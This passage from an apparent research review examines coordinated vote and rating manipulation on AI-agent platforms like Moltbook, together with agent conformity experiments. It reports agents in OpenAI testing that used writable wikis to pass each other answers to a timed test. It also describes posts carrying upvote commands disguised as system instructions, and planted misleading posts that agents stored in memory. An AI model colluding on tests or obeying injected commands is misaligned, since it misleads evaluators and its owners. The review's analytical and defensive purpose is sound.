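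Agents can post around the clock, but there is little evidence on how long their campaigns last. The Iranian accounts were active during the first half of 2026. By comparison, Meta publicly identified a Russian company behind the Doppelganger campaign in 2022 and was still removing new offshoots four years later. A campaign's survival may depend less on who or what does the posting than on whether someone keeps paying for new accounts. Using open models removes one weak point, since no AI company can shut off a model that operators run on their own hardware, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Times.

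Agents have a clearer advantage in varying their wording. The coordinated Chinese-language accounts on X described earlier were exposed by their repeated wording. An agent can phrase every comment differently, which defeats a search for exact copies, but its comments may still resemble its teammates' in meaning. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between campaign posts in Orlando and colleagues' simulation was 0.89 to 0.91, compared with about 0.62 for posts by ordinary agents. A detector that compares meaning could find such a group, but it might also flag real fans who post similar things.

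The deliberating agents adapted by recommending sensible tactics, such as boosting posts that were already doing well and agreeing on key phrases. But the simulation had no moderators, so the agents never had to cope with losing accounts, as human operators regularly do. In Meta's report, one network that originated in France and Spain used patriotic advertisements to build an audience without breaking the rules on political advertising, then added political posts to that audience's feeds.

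Meta says it can still catch campaigns that use AI by looking at behaviour, technical indicators and links between accounts. But Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University told the Times that agents can "blend in and look more like a human user". Both may be right. Meta is judging its own defences, and it can only describe the networks it found.

Votes contain no text, so an agent's ability to write varied comments doesn't hide that ten accounts upvoted the same post within a minute. It could help indirectly, by giving each account a believable history of unrelated comments and votes. But agents probably improve on scripts less when manipulating vote counts than when writing comments and posts.

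### Coordination that nobody planned

Agents with different owners can behave alike because they use the same model, have similar instructions or start running at the same time. No one has to intend this, and the owners may not know of each other.

The simulation suggests that instructions matter more than the model. All 50 agents used the same model, yet the ordinary ones had a reshare similarity of only 0.11, while campaign agents given only the goal reached 0.28. This comparison probably understates the effect of a shared model, because the ordinary agents had varied profiles and came from opposing political camps. Thousands of agents whose owners never changed the default personality might be far more alike.

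In the goal-only version, the ten campaign agents didn't need to be run by the same person. Ten strangers who each told an agent to promote the same candidate with the same public hashtag would presumably have produced much the same pattern. A platform that saw only the agents' behaviour couldn't tell those strangers from one owner with ten accounts.

A shared schedule could add to the problem. Suppose a heartbeat wakes each of 1,200 agents every four hours, and 2% of them upvote a given new post. If their schedules are spread evenly, five agents wake each minute and the post gets a vote about every ten minutes. If they all wake on the hour, a post published just before then gets 24 votes at once, while an equally good post published just afterwards waits four hours for its votes. Under Reddit's old formula, a post with 24 votes ranks level with a one-vote post published about 17 hours later.

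This example is hypothetical, since Zhang and colleagues studied how heartbeats affect an agent's memory, not whether different agents vote at the same time. Agents' schedules would be spread out if each one started when the owner switched the agent on, but fixed clock times or a restart after an outage could make them coincide.

Even without any bunching, agents that think alike make votes less informative. If every pair of voters has the same correlation $\rho$ between their votes, then $n$ votes carry about as much information about the average opinion as this many independent ones:

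$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

A popularity ranking counts all 100 votes even when they are correlated. If the correlation between any two votes is 0.1, the 100 votes carry about as much information as nine independent votes, and if it is 0.3, about as much as three.

The same similarity can look like an attack. A method that flags accounts for sharing unusual targets, like the one used on the UK election data, would flag agents that merely have similar instructions. Agents that happen to agree don't break Meta's policy on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which covers networks that work together to mislead people with false identities. But an attacker could claim that ten agents voted alike only because they use the same model, and the voting record alone might not disprove it.

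### Training agents to win approval

Owners can also gain votes by changing what an agent writes. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over a simulated audience. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o mini played 20 audience members with different personalities, who compared two versions of each text, explained what they thought and chose one.

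The simpler training method taught the model to produce the version that the majority preferred. A second method, text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. For a source item $a$ and two versions $m_1$ and $m_2$, training with text feedback minimised

$$-\log \pi(m_y \mid a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to a text, $m_y$ is the winning version and $t_i$ is what audience member $i$ thought of the two. The weight $\lambda$ was 1. Without the second term, this is the simpler method.

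The researchers then had the trained and untrained models compete on 1,024 new items per task, and used GPT-4o to check the texts for false or misleading claims. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task | Model | Trained model preferred | False or misleading before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
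| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is the change from 1.66% to 4.79% in the first row, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. For Llama, disinformation on the same task fell by 28.9%. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour. Across both models, harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful.

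The direction is fairly consistent, but most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Some of the errors are also minor. In one example of disinformation, a post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article reported at least 78.

To test whether the gains held with people, the researchers showed human participants pairs of sales pitches written by Llama. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result. The researchers did not run this test on social media posts, so the 57.5% may reflect GPT-4o mini's preferences more than those of human readers.

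El and Zou's method would be vulnerable to planted votes if it used votes from a public platform, because those votes would influence what the model learns to write. Suppose 20 ordinary voters are indifferent between two posts and choose at random. Adding three planted votes raises the favoured post's chance of winning from 50% to about 75%. A group that did this repeatedly could teach an agent to write the way the group prefers, and the agent would keep doing so after the group stopped voting. El and Zou didn't study coordinated groups or popularity ranking, and their audience members chose without seeing each other's votes.

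## Whether AI agents follow vote counts and rankings

A group that lifts a post to the top of a forum gains little unless other agents read the post, upvote it or act on what it says. Position seems to strongly affect which posts agents react to, and apparent agreement among other agents can change what an agent tells its users. It is much less clear whether a vote count alone has either effect.

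### What agents read

AI agents can react mostly to the posts at the top of a feed, even though they usually receive the feed as one block of text and could in principle consider every post equally. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) simulated a version of X with 13,835 agents running on GPT-4o mini. At each of 20 steps, every agent received 40 real posts, newest first, and decided which to like, repost or comment on and which authors to follow. In unmodified feeds, 70% of these reactions went to the first three posts, so the average post in those places got about 29 times as many reactions as the average post further down.

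The researchers also replaced a few posts in some agents' feeds with news, and counted the reactions to news.

| Feed | Reactions to news per agent per step |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.03 |
| Two news posts added at random positions | 0.23 |
| The same two, shown as if celebrities had posted them | 0.35 |
| Four news posts added at random positions | 0.36 |
| The same two, moved to first and third place | 1.62 |

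Doubling the number of news posts raised reactions by 60%, while moving two posts to the top raised them sevenfold. The feeds were otherwise chronological, so being at the top didn't mean that anyone had approved of a post.

Li and colleagues can't tell whether the agents treated the order as a ranking or simply favoured the start of a long prompt. The difference doesn't matter to a group gaming a front page, because a site that returns posts in ranked order puts the top post at the start of the prompt. The size of the effect is less certain, because GPT-4o mini is an old and fairly small model, and newer ones may read long feeds more evenly.

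Agents outside the laboratory have also favoured the most visible pages, on wikis that had no votes. In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found that a few small German wikis accepted edits from inside their sandboxes, and used them to pass each other answers to a timed test. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed the edits of 1,201 usernames in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*. An agent could find a page by guessing its name or by looking at a list of the latest edits. When agents added to an existing page for the first time, they chose one that appeared in the last 100 edits 89% of the time, and their chance of picking a given page was close to its share of those 100 edits.

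The researchers also separated the effect of a page's current visibility from that of its past popularity. Among pages that similar numbers of agents had used, an agent was about eight times as likely to pick one with ten lines in the list as one with a single line. Among similarly visible pages, having a few previous authors roughly doubled the chance of being picked, but having fifty raised it no further.

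This isn't quite evidence that agents ignore popularity, since the list of edits didn't show how many others had used a page. Agents with the same task also often arrived at about the same time, so a recently edited page was more likely to contain what a newcomer needed. But if agents do favour recent activity for its own sake, an owner could exploit that by posting often, without any votes.

On Moltbook, many comments arrive too early for votes to have influenced them. *Form Without Function* reports that 52% of posts with comments received the first one within a minute. Those early commenters were presumably watching for new posts. Planted votes could influence only agents that look later or that sort by something other than time.

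### How agents vote on Moltbook

In Moltbook's first 40 days, agents wrote far more than they voted. These figures come from *Form Without Function*:

| | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1.31 million | 6.71 million |
| Average upvotes | 2.40 | 0.13 |
| Share with no upvotes | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Downvotes as a share of upvotes | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The agents' instructions partly explain this. An agent on a heartbeat downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it. The site's general guidance encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but they mostly ignored it until voting became an explicit step in the checklist. The low numbers therefore don't show that agents lack interest in each other's posts, and whoever edits the checklist could probably change voting across the site faster than any coordinated group could.

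Voting appears more widespread in later data. The 4.16 million posts that De Marzo and colleagues collected up to October 2026 had about 13.5 million votes, or 3.2 per post. Of the posts with at least one comment, 86% had an upvote. That isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures, which include posts without comments. But among roughly 739,000 posts that the researchers followed for three days, only about 18% had no upvotes.

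Ten planted votes would still stand out, because the median post with at least one comment and one upvote had about four upvotes. The average post received 99.4% of its three-day upvotes within the first 24 hours, so a post that falls behind on its first day has little chance of catching up.

### A ranking with almost no downvotes

Downvotes let readers correct a ranking directly. Suppose ten agents upvote a useless post and 100 unconnected agents then read it. If ten of those readers downvote it, they cancel the planted votes. Under Reddit's old formula, nine downvotes would remove the 12.5-hour advantage. If the disappointed readers leave without voting, the post keeps its ten votes.

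Readers on Moltbook rarely downvote. Downvotes typically make up 10% to 20% of votes on Reddit, according to *Form Without Function*, but they made up only 0.31% of Moltbook votes in the October data. Only 1.3% of posts with comments had received a downvote. Without downvotes, a planted post falls in the ranking only as it ages or as other posts collect more votes, whether or not anyone thought it was bad.

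Agents do sometimes object to posts, but in writing rather than through votes. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied a flood of posts for a token-trading scheme on Moltbook in February. In communities that weren't about such schemes, 305 of the 886 posts discussing it were complaints. A ranking based on votes doesn't count these complaints, and one that rewards comments could move a post up when agents criticise it in the comments.

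Because downvotes are scarce, a few planted ones can also have a large effect. Ten would push a post with the median four upvotes below zero, and other agents would be unlikely to notice and offset them. But the low overall rate comes mostly from ordinary posts that may have given agents little reason to object, so it isn't evidence of how they would vote on an obvious scam if their checklist told them to look for one.

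### Whether popular posts attract more votes

In early data from Moltbook, the top 1% of agents received 43.5% of all upvotes. De Marzo and colleagues found that comments per post also had a heavy tail, with enormous discussions on a few posts and little or none on most. They suggest that agents could produce such patterns by following majorities and favouring popular content.

However, the wiki study shows that a few pages can attract far more people than the rest even if nobody prefers popular pages. In its simplest model, each newcomer either created a page, with probability 0.26, or picked one of the last 100 edits at random and wrote on that page. Writing on a page put it back at the top of the list of edits, which made it more likely to be picked again. In the model, 2.8% of pages attracted at least 20 usernames, compared with 3.1% on the real wiki. A similar loop on Moltbook could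 concentrate attention even if no agent looked at vote counts.

The relationship between votes and comments differs from the one on human platforms. On Reddit, average upvotes grow roughly in proportion to the number of comments, $S$. On Moltbook they grow more slowly:

$$\text{average upvotes} \propto S^{0.79}$$

A post with ten times as many comments as another has about six times as many upvotes on average. De Marzo and colleagues tested four explanations for this gap. Large discussions didn't attract a larger share of downvotes, the poster's standing didn't account for the pattern, votes didn't stop much earlier than comments, and contentious discussions didn't get fewer upvotes for their size. Upvotes grew less than proportionally with comments in every test, and the researchers leave the cause open.

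They didn't test whether the same agents were commenting repeatedly. An agent can comment on a post many times but can presumably upvote it only once, so upvotes would grow more slowly than comments if larger discussions have more repeat commenters. In 39.5% of the threads with comments in the early data, a single agent other than the author wrote more than half of them. Counting distinct commenters instead of comments would show whether this matters. The exponent does differ from Reddit's, but without that count it is weak evidence about whether agents respond to votes.

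Author reputation has the same problem. In the October data, the rank correlation between a post's upvotes and its author's karma was 0.48, compared with 0.32 between upvotes and the number of comments. Agents might be rewarding authors they recognise as popular, but upvotes on a post also add to its author's karma, so they raise both figures.

Findings also differ on whether agents with more karma attract followers. Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, found a correlation of 0.43 between karma and followers in a sample of 3,050 posts. In the much larger dataset behind *Form Without Function*, the correlation was 0.001. A few accounts with very high karma and almost no activity may explain the difference, since ordinary correlations are sensitive to extreme values. The account with the most karma in the larger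 dataset had about 235,000 points but only four posts.

These correlations can't show that votes attract votes, because a post that agents like for other reasons will collect both early and late votes. In Muchnik, Aral and Taylor's experiment on a human platform, one planted upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. A researcher could repeat the experiment on a copy of Moltbook, keeping some posts at a fixed position so that only their displayed count changed.

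### How agents behave after winning upvotes

Votes might also affect the agents that receive them. Feng and colleagues calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its most upvoted one, for about 45,000 agents. The share was about 60% for the agents with the most karma and about 35% for those with the least. They conclude that agents post more after a success, and that popular agents respond most strongly.

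Chance alone would produce part of this pattern. If an agent writes $n$ posts and its most upvoted one is equally likely to be any of them, the expected share that comes afterwards is

$$\frac{n-1}{2n}$$

This is 33% for an agent with three posts and 47.5% for one with 20. The low figure for unpopular agents could therefore just mean that they wrote very little.

The 60% is above what chance predicts, but Moltbook was changing quickly at the time. Comments peaked between 4 and 6 February, and posting peaked about a week later. If votes peaked when comments did, many agents would have had their best post early and written most of their others afterwards, whether or not the votes encouraged them. A better test would compare how often similar agents posted over the same days, with and without a recent success.

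*MoltNet* also reports that agents' posts matched their stated persona less closely after their most upvoted post, based on a similarity score between each agent's profile and its posts. But among agents active for at least a week, average similarity fell over time, from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. Posts that follow an agent's most upvoted one are also later posts, so the passage of time could explain the drop, rather than the upvotes. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, discussed earlier, found that agents largely ignored community feedback, and the figures in *MoltNet* aren't strong enough to overturn that finding.

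### Conformity in controlled tests

Laboratory experiments give much clearer evidence that language models follow other people's apparent opinions. Many are based on Solomon Asch's 1950s studies, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer.

*Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) tested models from the Qwen, Gemma, Ovis and Mistral families on simple visual tasks, such as saying which of two lines matched a third. The models did these tasks well alone. The researchers then added a list of wrong answers, supposedly from other participants, and measured the probability that the model would answer wrongly too. With up to ten such answers, some models gave the same wrong answer as the group almost every time. In comparable experiments with people, the error rate levels off at 30% to 40%.

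Conformity reached its full strength only when the listed answers were nearly unanimous. In tests with Qwen2.5 32B, it dropped markedly when a fifth of the listed answers were correct, and almost disappeared when half were. Conformity was much higher on harder tasks. Models conformed more to scientists and judges, and less to children and chatbots. They also conformed more to participants who shared their assigned nationality or group. These results don't show whether an agent on Moltbook would see other agents as mere chatbots or as members of its own group.

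More recent models also conform, but selectively. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They first asked each model 100 times to fill in a missing word in a sentence, to see which words it used on its own. Each model then chose between two of the candidate words, with two other options as fillers, either alone or after seeing that other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

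| Word that the others picked | Average change with ten others, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One the model sometimes used itself | +49 |
| One it never used, close in meaning to its favourite | +30 |
| One it never used, with a partly similar meaning | +24 |
| One it never used, with a very different meaning | 0 |

Even one other participant moved the first figure by 22 points. Increasing the number from five to ten made little further difference. The models ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

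These results suggest that a coordinated group can sway an agent's choice between options it already finds acceptable, but can't easily make it accept one it considers plainly wrong. Many choices on ranked platforms are between acceptable options, such as which of several similar posts to upvote. But the experiment used only ten sentences, and choosing a word that fits a sentence slightly less well is different from accepting a false claim.

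In both experiments, the models saw a list of individual answers, similar to a comment thread, rather than a vote count. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gives some reason to think the difference matters. In group conversations among agents running on eight models, some agents privately disagreed with a position that others seemed to support. Removing a statement that the others appeared supportive reduced conformity by only 3.2 percentage points on average, while removing an instruction to fit in reduced it by 14. The agents apparently picked up the group's opinion from the conversation itself. The statement only repeated that opinion, so the result doesn't show that a vote count would have no effect on its own.

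Agents also don't seem very selective about whom they copy. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), agents made guesses over several rounds and could see each other's guesses. Language-model agents copied more than human participants did, but the correlation between how much an agent copied and how well it scored was only 0.25, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for two conventional search algorithms. If that carries over to forums, agents may copy a planted opinion as readily as a well-founded one.

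### From reading a post to acting on it

In the test closest to the situation on Moltbook, described in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, Zhang and colleagues built a private copy of the site and planted misleading posts on it. Some recommended a software version with a known security flaw, some promoted the riskier of two fictional financial services and some cited academic papers that didn't exist. The agents, which were OpenClaw agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, didn't vote. They read a post during a heartbeat, and then a user asked them a related question in the same session.

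The researchers varied whether a moderator or an ordinary account had written the post, and whether the comments all supported it or at least one raised doubts. Agreement in the comments mattered more than the author's status. When a moderator had written the post and every comment supported it, the agent's answer included the misleading advice up to 61% of the time.

That figure is for agents with a "bold" personality. Across the five personalities tested, the average was about 47%, and for "skeptical" agents it was 17%. Access to web search lowered the average only slightly, to about 44%, partly because the agents didn't always use it.

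The comparison doesn't isolate the number of supporters, because the version without consensus included a comment expressing doubt. That single warning may have caused most of the difference, much as a few correct answers did in Bellina and colleagues' experiments. The study is good evidence that ten supportive comments can mislead an agent if nobody contradicts them. It didn't vary the number of upvotes, so it doesn't show whether ten upvotes would have the same effect.

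The effect could also outlast the post's time on the front page. In a second test, the user sometimes asked the agent to save what it had learned before the session ended. When the user explicitly asked agents to review everything and save useful findings, they stored the misleading claim 91% of the time and acted on it in 76% of new sessions. When the user casually asked them to jot down anything interesting, the figures were 27% and 18%. Without a request, no agent stored the claim or was misled later. So a post that gets no votes from its audience and disappears within an hour might still influence the advice agents give long afterwards.

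In both tests, the researchers directed the agents to the planted post, so no ranking determined what the agents read. But they found that the effect persisted when agents came across the post in a larger feed of harmless ones. The experiments used OpenClaw as it was in January 2026, and its developers have since proposed changes to how it keeps heartbeat messages.

### Why agents conform in experiments but vote so little

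The conformity experiments and the Moltbook data measure different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. A model in a conformity experiment has to give an answer, and the experiment measures which one it picks. An agent on Moltbook can always do nothing, and for a while voting wasn't on its checklist. Agents that rarely vote might still follow the crowd when they do.

The experiments also make other opinions hard to miss, because the model sees one question with everyone else's answers next to it. On a forum, the vote count is one number among many in a long page of text, and most posts have too few votes to suggest a consensus, so the effect is probably smaller there. Some of Moltbook's votes also come from scripts and humans.

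Choosing a tool is more like the experiments than voting on Moltbook is. An agent that needs to convert a file has to pick a skill from a registry, where several may do the job and each may have a download or star count beside it. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found the most conformity under roughly these conditions, although their models saw other participants' answers, not download counts. Weak voting on Moltbook is therefore little reason to assume that agents will ignore inflated numbers when they have to choose something.

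## Coordinated votes and ratings observed among deployed AI agents

On a live platform, researchers have to compare posts that a group seems to have boosted with posts that it doesn't seem to have boosted. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) does this for Moltbook, using data on 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments from 28 January to 26 February 2026. This is a small sample of the site, since *Form Without Function* covers 1.31 million posts from a period only ten days longer.

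### Bursts of activity on Moltbook

Mukherjee and colleagues looked for *coordination episodes*, in which at least $k$ different agents comment on or upvote the same item within $\Delta$ minutes, early in the item's life. The main analysis used $k = 5$ and $\Delta = 10$. They merged overlapping windows into a single episode, so a post that agents keep commenting on for two hours has one long episode.

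The researchers found 5,479 episodes on posts, nearly one for every ten posts in the data. The average episode involved about nine agents and lasted four minutes, and 98.33% ended within a day. The definition makes that last figure almost inevitable, because an episode can last a day only if its bursts keep overlapping throughout.

Posts with an episode received about six times as many comments and upvotes (506% more) in their first five days as matched posts without one. They also had about 3.4 times as much exposure (243% more). The researchers estimated exposure by saving copies of Moltbook's feeds about twice a day and counting how many copies each post appeared in.

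Mukherjee and colleagues present both figures as associations and don't claim that coordination caused the difference. It's still worth examining how much of the difference could arise without a coordinated group.

### Why popular posts would look coordinated

Suppose nobody on a forum coordinates. Out of 100 posts, 90 get two comments each, and ten interesting ones get 12 each, mostly within a few minutes. Under the definition, the ten popular posts would count as coordinated, with 500% more comments than the rest.

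The measure of early engagement makes this worse because it includes the burst itself. The average post in the data had about 1.8 comments. If each of the roughly nine agents in an average episode left one comment and nobody else responded, the post would have about five times the average number. To find out whether a burst attracts an audience, the researchers would have to exclude the burst and count only later reactions from other agents.

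The exposure figure doesn't have this problem, but cause and effect could be reversed. Agents comment on what they see, so a post at the top of a feed will tend to get bursts of comments. *Form Without Function* gives the default heartbeat interval as 30 minutes, much shorter than in Li's account. If 1,000 agents check the feed at that interval and 2% of them comment on the top post, it gets about seven comments every ten minutes. That is enough for an episode, even if no two agents share an owner or a plan.

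The most discussed post in the data warned other agents that skill files are unsigned code that could contain malware, and 895 agents commented on it. At least five of them probably commented within ten minutes of each other, but many agents might respond to a malware warning without coordinating.

It isn't clear which posts the paper counted as coordinated. One part of the paper requires only a burst, while another also requires that Moltbook marked the post as spam. Nobody checked the labels by hand, and the researchers acknowledge that the site's spam marks can be late, incomplete or wrong. If the comparison required a spam mark, the coordinated posts are more likely to be manipulation, but which posts were included also depends on what Moltbook's moderation caught.

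### How close the matches were

Each matched post came from the same community as the coordinated one and from around the same time, such as the same day or hour. Mukherjee and colleagues also mention matching on factors like how active the author was or how visible the post was at first, but they don't report how similar the matched and coordinated posts were.

Matching posts by community does little here, because half of all posts were in one community, "general". An unusually interesting post there could be matched with a routine greeting from the same afternoon. The matched posts also had to be without an episode, which rules out most posts that became popular quickly for any reason.

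The study of repeated reposts on X, described earlier, used a better design because it matched posts on their earlier growth. An equivalent study of Moltbook would compare pairs of posts that had the same votes, comments and position before one of them received a burst.

A stronger sign of coordination would be the same accounts repeatedly appearing together, which is how researchers identified coordinated accounts in the UK election data. *MoltGraph* records two agents, moltalphahk and ahmiao, that replied to each other 260 times, mostly on different posts. Another two, Subtext and cybercentry, both commented on the same 211 posts. But they were also among the most prolific commenters, with 2,204 and 1,671 comments. If each had spread its comments at random over all the posts, they would have overlapped on about 64. Agents that prefer new posts in busy communities would overlap far more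 often, so even 211 shared posts isn't clear evidence of a common plan.

### Missing votes and thin exposure data

Although the definition includes upvotes, *MoltGraph* is probably almost entirely about comments. It contains 158,924 timestamped engagement events, which include writing posts and comments. The 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments add up to 158,965, so almost none of the events are likely to be individual upvotes. If so, the study can't have detected ten agents that upvoted a post without commenting.

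This also affects how to interpret the exposure figure. Formulas like Reddit's old one rank posts only by votes and age, so comments can't raise a post directly. If Moltbook's main ranking works the same way, a burst of comments could result from high exposure or accompany the votes that produced it, but the comments wouldn't have directly raised the post.

The exposure data are also sparse. The 31 saved copies of feeds were 10.5 hours apart on average, so they span only about 13 of the 30 days. A post that spent one hour near the top had roughly a one in ten chance of appearing in a copy.

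The copies contain 3,100 sightings of posts in total. Yet Mukherjee and colleagues report that 87.23% of coordinated posts appeared in at least one copy. 87.23% of 5,479 posts is about 4,780, which is more than the number of sightings. The percentage must therefore refer to a smaller group of posts, but Mukherjee and colleagues don't explain which.

The researchers repeated the analysis with thresholds of three, five and seven agents and windows of five and ten minutes. Coordinated posts had more engagement and exposure under all six combinations, with increases of 352% to 506% for engagement and 102% to 243% for exposure. The main setting gave the largest increases in both.

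In one of these checks, lowering the threshold from five agents in ten minutes to three reduced the number of episodes from 5,479 to 5,010. The lower threshold should find at least as many posts, because any post that attracts five agents in ten minutes has also attracted three. Merging nearby bursts could reduce the number of episodes, but the paper also gives 5,479 as the number of coordinated posts, which merging wouldn't affect.

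About a fifth of the agents (2,328) were linked to the X account of Moltbook's creator. No other X account was linked to more than four. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the creator's high count to maintenance and testing. When they excluded the site's own accounts, the number of coordinated posts fell to 2,375, the increase in engagement fell to 365%, and the increase in exposure fell to 105%.

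That check may have removed posts it wasn't meant to. The ten agents whose posts attracted the most discussion were all linked to the creator's account, which would be surprising if the account was used only for tests and maintenance. Some of the links could be errors in the data, in which case the researchers removed popular posts by ordinary agents and the lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate.

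*MoltGraph* is good evidence that bursts of comments and high exposure are correlated on Moltbook. It provides very little evidence that a small group can cause the exposure, so the 506% and 243% figures shouldn't be used as estimates of what such a group gains.

### The "Karma for Karma" flood

Some coordinated activity on Moltbook is much easier to recognise. On 31 January 2026, two accounts called Hackerclaw and thehackerman published 5,295 posts that promised "Karma for Karma" and called for an end to humans. According to *When Agents Talk*, they published one test post at 04:24 UTC, 199 posts in one minute that afternoon, 4,999 within a minute at 16:06, and another 96 in the evening.

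One operator probably controlled the accounts and used a script to post through Moltbook's programming interface. The flood is therefore an example of what one person could do on a site for agents, not of AI agents working together.

*When Agents Talk* gives no vote counts or feed positions for these posts, so it doesn't show whether the flood gained any visibility. The posts must have filled the chronological feed as they arrived, but probably not for long. Chen and colleagues counted 188,592 posts over 11 days around that time, an average of 12 per minute. At that rate, newer posts would have pushed the flood off a list of the 25 newest about two minutes after it stopped. An agent that checked the list every half hour would have had about a one in ten chance of seeing any of it.

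Each of the 4,999 copies would have needed its own votes to rise in a ranking based on votes. Moltbook's agents could have supplied those votes, since the posts offered them karma in return, but there is no record of whether any did.

The same two accounts also ran a second campaign that day, bringing their total to 7,179 posts. Other agents clearly didn't downvote these posts in large numbers. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, counted only 11,197 downvotes on the whole site up to 4 February, compared with 3.4 million upvotes. Even if all of those downvotes had gone to the two accounts' posts, they would have averaged fewer than two per post.

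### Recruiting other people's agents

The second campaign's 1,884 posts opened with a friendly greeting but also contained commands to upvote and follow, which were disguised as system instructions. An agent that mistook these commands for instructions from its owner or the platform might have carried them out.

If this works, a group doesn't need many accounts of its own. A person with two accounts could collect votes from hundreds of agents with different owners, and each vote would come from a genuine account with a normal history. Human voters can also respond to requests for votes, but they are unlikely to mistake a stranger's post for an order from their employer.

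*When Agents Talk* found other posts that tried to get agents to vote, including one that urgently demanded three upvotes and gave the command for casting them. Some agents simply asked for upvotes, and Li, Ma and colleagues quote one that did so to help its owner find a girlfriend. Neither study measured how many agents complied. Zhang and colleagues planted misleading posts on their private copy of Moltbook and showed that agents can pick up bad advice from a post, but repeating a claim to a user is different from obeying a command to vote.

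### What happened to other floods

Agents often flooded Moltbook with posts in its first weeks, and many of those posts later disappeared. Chen and colleagues collected the site's posts twice and found that 57,093 posts from the first collection were missing from the second, on 16 February. About 87% of the missing posts contained keywords typical of spam, mostly from schemes for creating cryptocurrency tokens. On 9 February alone, agents published 57,113 posts, and the site later deleted 89% of them as spam. The deleted posts may have been visible for hours or days first.

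Spam also seems to have attracted fewer votes per post. In *Agents in the Wild* (2026), posts with words related to cryptocurrency received 35% more comments than other posts but had an average score of 34.3, compared with 96.3 for the others. This comparison is rough because one of the keywords was "molt", part of the site's own name, so the cryptocurrency group included many posts that had nothing to do with cryptocurrency. A few posts with very high scores could also explain much of the difference between the averages.

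Some operators flooded posts with comments instead. De Marzo and colleagues noticed posts with suspicious comment totals, such as 505, 1,005 and 1,505, which they attribute to limits in Moltbook's interface. They classed a post as flooded if fewer than half of its comments were unique, or if it had fewer than 20 different commenters for every 100 comments. By this test, 33,578 posts were flooded, averaging about 300 comments each. They excluded these posts from their analysis, so they didn't examine whether the flooding made the posts more visible.

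Comment floods could also distort the averages in *MoltGraph*. In one small community, crab-rave, 11 posts had 4,332 comments between them, more than 4% of all comments in the dataset. If even a few such posts counted as coordinated, they would raise the average engagement of the whole group, even if no one outside it had responded.

### Agents with ratings from linked reviewers

ERC-8004, the standard that lets agents check each other's records before hiring, sets up registries on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that anyone can read. One registry lists agents, and another records ratings of them. An agent's owner and authorised operators can't rate it, but any other account can, without proving that it has used the agent's services.

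For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every rating on three blockchains from the registries' launch in early 2026 until 13 May. They suspected that many reviewers weren't independent, so they used payment records to look for links between them.

A new blockchain account, or wallet, needs currency to pay transaction fees, so somebody has to send it money first. Xiong and colleagues traced this first payment for each reviewer. They flagged a group of reviewers as likely Sybil accounts if their first payments led back to the same wallet, directly or through other reviewers. They also linked reviewers across blockchains if the same wallet had funded them. They then recalculated every agent's average rating without the flagged reviewers.

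| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged ratings where others remained | +11.0 points | −9.1 points | −0.2 points |

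On BNB Smart Chain and Base, most agents' reputations came entirely from flagged reviewers' ratings. On Ethereum, too, most reviewers were flagged, but they wrote fewer than half of the ratings.

### What a shared funder shows

Two wallets with the same first funder may belong to different people. People often fund a new wallet by withdrawing money from a cryptocurrency exchange, which may pay thousands of unrelated customers from one wallet. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) as possible funders, but they don't mention excluding exchanges' wallets.

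Platforms that help people register agents could cause the same problem. Nookplot, one such platform, appears to have registered nearly 7,000 identities on Base and transferred almost all of them to separate wallets. If a platform like this also paid its users' first fees, the method would flag every user who went on to rate an agent. *AgentValve* (2026), which cites the study's results, calls the flagged groups "candidate coordinated campaigns", which is fairer than calling them all proven Sybil accounts.

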